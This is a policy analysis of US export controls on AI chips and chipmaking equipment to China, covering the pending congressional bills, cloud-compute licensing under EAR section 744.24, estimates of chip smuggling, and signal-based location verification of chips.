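Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. With *k* at 0.3, an EUV machine (wavelength 13.5 nm, aperture 0.33) prints a half-pitch of about 12 nm. The best older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water under the lens (wavelength 193 nm, aperture 1.35), reach about 43 nm. To print equally fine lines with them, a fab has to pattern a single layer in several steps, and each extra step takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC makes its most advanced chips this way because ASML has never delivered an EUV machine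 to China. The Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019.

The Netherlands and Japan tightened their own rules in 2023 after talks with Washington. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July. In September the Dutch began requiring licences for ASML's newer DUV immersion machines, and a year later extended the requirement to two older models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought more foreign-made machines under US law but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with comparable controls.

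Announcing controls in stages gave Chinese companies time to stock up, as BIS had feared. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose 35% in 2024 to $49.6 billion, according to SEMI, the equipment industry's association. China provided 36% of ASML's revenue that year, and ASML expects the share to be about 20% in 2026.

Allied rules have also been looser than American ones on maintenance. In 2022, US companies had to withdraw their engineers from advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML could keep servicing machines it had already sold, using non-American staff. Lithography machines need regular repairs and spare parts, so limits on servicing affect the chips China makes today, while limits on sales mainly affect those it could make in future. American manufacturers complain that they lose business to Dutch and Japanese competitors while the rules have little effect on China.

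### The bills in Congress

Three bills would write parts of this policy into law, and their sponsors want to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. None had become law as of 4 December 2026. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that day that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include them. Congressional leaders expected to publish the final text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

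That outcome is likely but not certain. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but Nvidia and the White House successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 bill. This time the White House added its own provisions on rented compute to one of the bills, and officials gave technical advice on another. However, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the administration had not endorsed the bills.

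The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, describe a permanent one. The final text may therefore differ from earlier drafts. Either version would bind the Commerce Department, which can now permit or block sales without asking Congress. The Act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing rule changes, which could make it harder for later administrations to loosen the rules, according to The Standard. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, so the ban as Eastland describes it would not settle whether China can buy H200s.

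Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply US controls to foreign equipment makers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The version Eastland describes would require them to get American permission instead. The act would close the gap between American and allied rules, but it could also lead foreign equipment makers to stop using American parts in their machines to avoid US controls. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips after export.

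### What has happened to China's chip industry

Reliable figures on Chinese output are scarce, and many come from people with a stake in the answer. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 12,500, so the planned output totals about 7.5 billion TPP. If all 880,000 foreign chips that Commerce approved matched an H200, they would have given China almost 14 billion TPP, nearly twice the planned 910C output.

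Some of Huawei's early chips used processors made by Taiwan's TSMC. CSIS believes Huawei got two million of these processors, which would be enough for a million 910C chips, since each combines two. Huawei's sales growth during 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how well SMIC's own fabs were doing.

Yield, the share of processors on a wafer that work, is a better guide to SMIC's fabs. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on Huawei's Ascend processors was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. If a wafer has room for 80 processors, a thousand wafers would give 16,000 working ones at a 20% yield and 32,000 at 40%. Each finished 910C uses two, so output would rise from 8,000 to 16,000. SMIC can double Huawei's supply this way without new machines, and export controls cannot prevent it from learning on machines it already has.

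SMIC has also improved its process. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone processor and found that SMIC had made it with a more advanced process than its earlier 7 nm generation, but one clearly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC started 5 nm production in 2020. Memory may now limit Huawei more than processors do. China still has no significant supplier of high-bandwidth memory, although Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use its own design in its 2026 chips.

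Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, China, that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. China can learn from ASML's experience and buy used parts, but it still has to match the German mirrors and lasers in ASML's machines.

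Export controls have so far contributed to the gap in computing power described earlier, with about 10% of AI compute in China and 72% in the United States. Some of this gap would exist without them, because American companies have spent far more on data centres.

Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek wrote in its 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model knows less about the world than the leading private models because its training run was smaller. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, and put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% at most. Companies that want to buy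 American chips have some reason to stress the shortage, but a developer gains little by admitting a weakness in a technical paper, as DeepSeek did.

American companies have lost sales. Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, 13% of its revenue, and wrote off $4.5 billion in the following quarter after BIS restricted the H20. Its revenue from Chinese data centres is now close to zero, although it earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. The industry's main lobby group, SIA (2024), argues that such losses weaken American technology in the long run, because more than 80% of American chip sales go to customers abroad and this income pays for the research that keeps the companies ahead.

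The argument that export controls reduce sales is weak for AI chips as long as memory is scarce, because Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes to other buyers. A chip sold to Tencent would have meant one fewer for Microsoft or a buyer in the Gulf. Nvidia would lose sales because of the controls if demand elsewhere fell. Equipment makers are already more exposed, since they may have no other customer for a machine that China would have bought.

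### Buying time or speeding up substitution

Supporters claim that controls buy time, and growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much. If a country has a fraction *f* of the leader's compute, and both countries' compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches the leader's present level after ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*g*) years. If China has 10/72 of the American total and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that takes 2.2 years. If China had to rely on Huawei alone, whose output is 4% of Nvidia's, it would take 3.5 years.

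Better algorithms shorten the delay. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls 3-fold a year, China's effective compute for matching the leader's best current model grows 7.5-fold a year, and the delays fall to about one year and 1.6 years. These estimates depend on China's compute growing as fast as the leader's and on China devoting the same share of its chips to its largest training run. They also overstate the effect of controls, because they attribute the whole gap to them.

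Critics answer that the controls gave China's chip industry demanding customers, which the state could not easily buy. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies bought Nvidia's chips and used its software. Companies that can't get Nvidia's chips have to buy from Huawei, report faults and help fix them. Orders also give chipmakers experience, which Goldberg and colleagues found lowers costs for older chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made a similar argument for years, though Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in selling to China.

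This criticism applies much more to controls on chips than on machines. Selling foreign chips to China takes orders away from Huawei, whereas selling lithography machines to Chinese fabs helps Huawei fill its orders. Someone who fears that China will replace foreign chips with its own could therefore, without contradiction, support selling it older chips while denying it machines. The H200 policy came close to this, since the administration left the machine controls in place.

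The plan works only if China lets its companies buy foreign chips. China created the Big Fund before the United States restricted AI chips, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States had allowed its sale. If the Chinese government would reserve the market for domestic producers even without controls, the controls do little to speed up substitution. But China may prefer to import foreign chips to train its best models while keeping enough orders at home to support Huawei. In that case, extra imports would narrow the gap in AI without slowing China's chip industry much.

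Better data could settle part of this. Researchers could have watched whether Tencent and Alibaba cut their orders from Huawei once H200s arrived, but none had been delivered by May 2026. They could also compare similar products with and without controls, since Chinese equipment makers have been gaining sales in many categories. If these companies gained share much faster in the controlled categories, starting soon after each rule, the controls probably caused the difference. If their share rose equally fast in controlled and uncontrolled categories, Chinese industrial policy is the better explanation.

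To judge how much time the controls have gained, analysts need to know how many working processors SMIC makes each month, how much high-bandwidth memory China produces, and what share of large Chinese training runs use domestic chips. They also need to compare how far Chinese models lag behind American ones with the gap in compute. If Chinese models catch up while the compute gap widens, chips matter less than supporters of the controls believe. For the machine controls, the most important indicator will be the date a Chinese EUV machine produces its first commercial chips. If that happens in 2028, the EUV controls will have lasted nine years, and foreign governments will lose their strongest means of limiting what Chinese fabs can make.

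## Rented computing power and know-your-customer rules

Export controls govern where a chip goes, but a company can use a chip without moving it. Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 2,000 Nvidia H100s by the hour from a data centre in Malaysia. It sends its program and data over the internet, trains a model on the chips in Malaysia, and downloads the trained model as a file. The company gets most of the benefit of owning the chips, even though none of them enter China.

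Renting computing power to Chinese companies was a large business before the United States restricted it. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about 3 GW of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

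Renting out chips, unlike selling them, lets the cloud company keep possession of them. The company can see how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, and can end the customer's access.

### Controlling a good and controlling a service

A control on a service applies to what one company does for another, even if nothing changes hands, whereas a control on a good depends on where it goes and who receives it. American export law mostly covers goods, software and technology, so for years BIS left cloud computing alone. In January 2009 it issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity did not fall under its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user.

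The chip rule of October 2023 made the status of rented chips less clear, because it required a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in China but did not say whether renting counted. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers was a sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains.

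BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, requiring a supplier to get a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. BIS encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves, although National Law Review objects that the agency is applying its new interpretation retroactively. Nvidia seems to have used the same test. Earlier in November 2026, it told data centres that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

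The November 2026 rule regulates rented computing power by controlling the chips that provide it. BIS treats a chip subject to American export controls as remaining under its authority after the sale, and a forbidden new use as a fresh transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly allows all of this. BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to remote use of chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed that bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not finish it before the current term ends in January 2027. The White House's provisions on rented compute in the annual defence bill could instead settle whether BIS has this authority.

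### How the data-centre rule works

The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. A licence is needed to send AI chips or servers to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. The companies are those headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

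The new test and the older 50% test can give opposite results:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Share of the data centre | Aggregate TPP rented | Over 50%? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | No | Yes |

BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which share resources or workloads as if they were one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings. A digital link is enough for data centres to count as linked. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers in other countries that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one, so renting through a middleman does not help either. If a software firm in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s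 to train a model for a bank in Beijing, the data centre needs to treat that as Chinese use.

The duty can also arise years after the chips are installed. A data centre in Norway might buy its chips without a licence, serve only European customers, and later sign a contract with Alibaba. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the owner or operator responsible for getting a licence at that point. An operator is liable even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers must warn their customers of this in writing when they ship chips without a licence.

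To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier such as Nvidia or another server seller is expected to have records of how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted places, because BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through spin-offs and restructurings. If the data centre cannot or will not share this information, the supplier is legally presumed to have known of the forbidden use.

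Data centres that already sold this much computing power to Chinese companies have from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". BIS cannot inspect a Malaysian data centre uninvited, but it could restrict the operator's access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, which the operator will probably want. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip rules for countries that tolerate evasion.

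BIS will decide applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the agency has not said which factors it will weigh, or what happens to a data centre that applies but has no licence when the 90 days run out.

Commercial recommender systems, which only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the videos in a social media feed, are exempt. BIS does not think they pose the same threat. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The exemption is uncertain, because Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction under which operators serving recommender systems would also need a licence after 90 days. It will also be hard to police, because the same chip can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and the supplier has to know which it is doing.

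### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP) equals about 760 H100 chips, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each. According to National Law Review, that is 95 servers with eight chips each, or five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power per customer each year without a licence.

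With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second (12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion). At 40% of that peak, a run of *C* operations takes *C* ÷ (3 × 10^17) seconds.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | 4 days |
| 10^24 | 39 days |
| 10^25 | About 1 year |
| 10^26 | Almost 11 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times.

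The limit thus rules out renting enough chips in one place, without a licence, to train a model as large as those the leading American companies now build, but it still allows renting enough to train a very good one. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 add up to 32 million TPP, so renting them would now require a licence. But a company with 757 of them, just under the threshold, could do the same 2.8 million chip-hours in about five months instead of two. It could also adapt an existing open model in days, or run one for many users. As algorithms improve, the same allowance will train better models every year.

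The bigger gap is in the United States. National Law Review explains that the rule does not limit what Chinese companies rent there, because chips in an American data centre have not been exported. A Chinese developer that needs a licence for 800 H100s in Malaysia may not need one under this rule for 8,000 in Virginia. American officials can at least demand records from an operator in Virginia, and Congress could close the gap with a law on cloud services.

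### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Researchers had proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute, mainly for safety, before BIS adopted them. The idea comes from banking, where banks must identify their clients and report suspicious transactions. Cloud companies are in a similar position because many AI developers rent chips from them, and they already measure customers' usage for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) gives cloud companies four jobs: securing the systems they host, keeping records, checking what customers are doing and acting against those who break the rules.

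Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a way for providers to detect large training runs without reading customers' data or code. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the provider would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. An H100 at 40% of its peak performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. If the first warning came at 10% of a threshold that size, the provider would contact the customer after about 7 million chip-hours.

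Chip-hours alone don't show whether a customer is training a model or running one, but patterns of power use, network traffic and memory activity can help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests used ordinary jobs, and no one has systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work. Honest customers would also trigger false alarms. If 500 of a provider's 10,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software correctly classifies 95% of both training runs and other jobs, it will flag 475 training runs and 475 other jobs.

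The United States came close to requiring reports of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered clusters linked by a fast network that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, about 130 times the speed that corresponds to BIS's new threshold. Cloud companies were to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models.

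The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for cloud companies in January 2024, and in September BIS proposed quarterly reports from developers and owners of large clusters. Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks in the cloud rules also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, and the revocation left that order in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes Biden's order as proof that cloud reporting is workable. That seems too generous, because the cloud companies' duties had not yet taken effect.

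### Evasion, privacy and the cost to allies

Customers can get round such warnings by splitting a run among providers. In the example above, a developer that used 20 cloud companies equally would need 3.5 million chip-hours at each and never reach the first warning. BIS's test for linked data centres does not solve this, since a provider may not know that its customer has connected its chips to someone else's. A regulator could catch the developer by collecting usage reports from every provider and adding them up. Reports from the few largest owners would cover most of the world's AI compute, but a customer that wants to hide will prefer small providers. Section 744.24 does not set up a central count of usage. Suppliers keep the ownership records, and BIS can ask to see them.

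Customers can hide behind shell companies, as they do in banking. A Chinese developer could rent computing power through a Dubai firm whose registered owner is a local lawyer. Ownership checks will miss some of these arrangements, particularly where company registers are secret. But a new firm with no products that suddenly needs 1,000 AI chips is conspicuous, and a rental lasts for months, which gives the provider time to find out who is paying. Katten recommends contracts that let data centres audit customers, suspend them and end the service, which a company cannot do once it has sold its chips to a front.

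Customers also lose some privacy under KYC for compute. Egan and Heim's method needs little more than billing data, but classifying workloads requires closer monitoring, and a list of who trains what would be valuable to competitors and spies. The American rule also requires data centres to share information about their customers with their chip suppliers, some of which are also their competitors. Google, for instance, both supplies TPUs and rents out computing power. Data centres could instead show their records to an independent auditor, who would tell the supplier only whether they had passed, but BIS would have to accept this as sufficient proof.

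Much of the compliance work falls on foreign companies. A data centre in Germany or Japan can still buy American chips for ordinary customers without a licence under this control, but it has to investigate who owns those customers and track how much computing power each group of them uses. Katten advises lenders to check the same things before they finance a project. The rule favours data centres in the United States, which can serve Chinese customers without these checks, over data centres abroad, including those owned by American companies such as Amazon. Allied governments may reasonably ask why their companies should turn away business that operators in the United States can accept.

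Customers and data centres could also switch to hardware outside American control. For now they have few alternatives, because American rules cover TSMC's AI chips and Huawei can't make enough to replace them. According to Mondaq, BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" its regulations. The warning should deter data centres that depend on American suppliers, but it will have less effect as Huawei's output grows, because a Malaysian data centre full of Ascend chips, for example, would have no American supplier to demand its customer records.

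### Screening owners instead of training runs

The rule's main test is who owns the customer, which is a poor guide to whether a training run is dangerous. A Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s to analyse X-rays needs a licence. A British or American company faces no requirements under this rule if it rents 50,000 in Norway to train a model that might help people make biological weapons. BIS justified the rule, like its earlier chip controls, by citing what adversaries could do with AI. It did not cite accidents or systems that escape their developers' control, which can start in any country.

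The May 2025 warning came closer to a safety rule because it concerned models that could support weapons or military intelligence, but it too applied only to work for companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS could still consider the content of the work when it decides on licences. For example, it could approve the hospital's application quickly and make approval of a large language model conditional on safety tests. BIS has not published its criteria, so no one outside the government knows whether it intends to do this.

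Refusing licences could also weaken oversight. A Chinese developer that rents computing power from a foreign cloud uses machines that the provider can monitor and switch off, but foreign governments can do neither if the developer trains on Huawei chips in China. Whether refusal is worth that loss depends on how much computing power the developer can get at home. A refusal may delay its model or make it smaller while Huawei's chips are scarce, but once they are plentiful, the main effect will be that outsiders know less about the model.

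A safety rule could use much of the system that data centres are now building. They will have to identify their customers, trace ownership and add up the computing power that each corporate group uses across linked sites. A regulator looking for dangerous training runs would need the same information about customers of every nationality, but with a much higher threshold so that the rule leaves ordinary users alone. The regulator would also need some description of what the largest customers are training. The rule would have to cover data centres in the United States, where most frontier models are made, and companies that train on their own chips and so have no cloud provider to report them.

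## Tracking chips after they are sold

The rules on rented computing power assume that chips stay in the data centre that bought them, but some end up elsewhere. Diversion is the movement of legally sold chips to a buyer, place or use that the licence or the law forbids. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users. Others pass through a server builder, a distributor and one of many small resellers, and each sale makes it harder to find out who has them.

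*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that under American law, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later diversion only if they knew the reseller intended it. They must ask questions when they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid the answers. Foreign resellers are liable too, but American prosecutors usually need another government's help to arrest one. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.

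### How many chips have been diverted

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who reported their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

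Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and counts computing power instead of chips. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, close to the bottom of that range, so most of the uncertainty is about undetected smuggling.

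Even a small share of the smuggled chips would matter for frontier AI. About 33,000 H100s, only 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled, can complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months at 40% of peak speed. CNAS (2023) hoped enforcement could limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year.

Epoch AI found that Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because a seller in Malaysia has to hide a shipment that breaks American law, while the buyer in China may have no reason to. But differences in how countries record goods in transit could also account for some of the gap, and not every server contains AI chips.

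Prosecutors have described some very large shipments:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a ring that exported at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Amo.
- In March 2026 it charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports the allegation that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks of 2025.
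- On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

Journalists have found similar amounts. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress in written testimony that The Information, a technology news site, had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in 2024. Each offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

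Researchers who count only individually documented shipments arrive at much lower totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, traced several routes into China, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* puts the identifiable regional shipments at $13.4 million between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS counted only records that name the chip, and a smuggler would leave the name out.

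A newer method uses traces left in finished models to identify the chips they were trained on. Before training starts, software fills a model with pseudorandom numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the type of GPU. The researcher Will Depue matched six recent models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*. His method also correctly identified the hardware for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. This is good evidence that Chinese companies used Blackwell chips, but weak evidence of smuggling, because the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

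Nvidia says diversion is negligible. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the amount authorities and journalists had found was tiny compared with the capacity China already has, Infobae reports. A year earlier its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Epoch AI's tally of reported cases contradicts both statements. The compute diverted in those cases equals about a quarter of all the compute China bought legally or made itself. Diverted chips could still be a small part of Nvidia's worldwide sales.

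### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought $4.6 billion of hardware, according to C4ADS. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating for more than a year whether some of its Nvidia chips went to China. El Español cites a Reuters report that a Megaspeed executive allegedly arranged at least $7.5 billion of chip shipments to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys export law.

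Huang said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's sites and "counted every one" of its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The count is some evidence, but Nvidia had a financial interest in the result, and any count goes out of date. In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract for 68.4 megawatts of capacity. If that space was full, roughly 34,000 chips had to go somewhere else.

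BIS has few people to check such claims. In 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees to cover all controlled exports, from machine tools to software. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. In the early 2020s BIS carried out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, visiting buyers around the world to confirm that they had the goods and were using them as declared. These checks covered many products besides AI chips.

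The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than double the agency's 2024 budget. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They suggest that private auditors accredited by BIS could do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet.

### Ways to check on a chip

Regulators can ask the owner where a chip is, keep a registry of who bought it, inspect it in person, or have the chip respond to a signal. Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, in which the owner has a day or two to ship a particular chip to a nearby American embassy. The ratings of assurance and intrusion below largely follow theirs, except for the registry, which they treat as an aid to other methods.

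| Method | Cost | Assurance | Intrusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's declaration, with export papers | Very low | Low | Low | Owners can lie and forge documents |
| Registry of sales | Low to moderate | Low by itself | Moderate, since it reveals customers | Unreported resales |
| Site inspection | High | High on the day | High | Staged visits, and chips that move afterwards |
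| Random return request | Moderate | High | Moderate | Embassies need staff and secure storage |
| Signal-based location check | Low per chip | High, if the chip's key is secure | Low | Chips that are offline or on slow networks |

A registry makes the other methods more useful because an inspector has to know which chips should be in the building. Even with a registry, inspectors can be fooled. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can make such deception harder by switching on some of the machines. Video inspections cost less, but the video could be faked.

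Inspectors and embassies can check a random sample of an owner's chips instead of every chip. If the owner has secretly moved a share *d* of a large stock and officials choose *n* serial numbers at random, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. With 30 picks, they have a 96% chance of catching an owner who has moved 10% of its chips, but only a 26% chance if the owner has moved 1%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting the wholesale diversion that prosecutors describe, but it often misses an owner who moves a small share of its chips gradually.

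Returning a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators already had to replace about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### How a signal-based location check works

Advanced AI chips contain a private key, a secret number that lets a chip sign a message in a way no other chip can. A location check uses that key and a clock:

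1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, a random number the chip cannot predict.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature against a public record, which confirms which chip replied.
4. The server measures the time between challenge and reply.
5. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must lie within the range of every one of them.

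The delay limits the distance because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

distance ≤ 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. If the chip were actually in Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,600 km from the server, it could not reply in less than 17.3 milliseconds.

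| Round trip to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 milliseconds | 900 km | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 2,250 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | Yes |

A chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur could produce any of these results. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed, so a signal would take 3 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable. Bends in the cable and the time the chip takes to compute its signature add further delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that indirect routes and network congestion also change the relationship between delay and distance. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is weak evidence that it is far away.

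More servers help, since one in Kuala Lumpur could confirm the chip's location even on a poor network. Locating chips near borders is still difficult. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule China out. Regulators could get tighter estimates by assuming the usual speed of internet traffic, but a chip on an unusually fast private link would then appear closer to the server than it was, a problem the 150 km limit does not have.

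The method works only if the key stays in the chip and the servers are trustworthy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the security of the key as the main issue, because anyone who extracted it could respond from somewhere else. A chip in a crate or warehouse can't respond, so the method misses diversion in transit. With a registry, officials would at least notice when a chip they expected to respond had not.

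Researchers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald later estimated just under $1 million for the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Spread over a million chips, the higher server estimate is $12.50 per chip each year, a trivial sum for hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

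Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is more cautious. Its *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares the methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It finds that signal-based checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections and scale better, but it calls their cost "non-trivial" and says their shortcomings have had too little attention. CSET recommends using the signals to generate leads and sending inspectors to follow them up. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and having a certified third party run the servers so that chipmakers do not police their own customers.

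### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026 and was one of the three bills awaiting the final text of the annual defence bill on 4 December. Eastland expects it to direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard.

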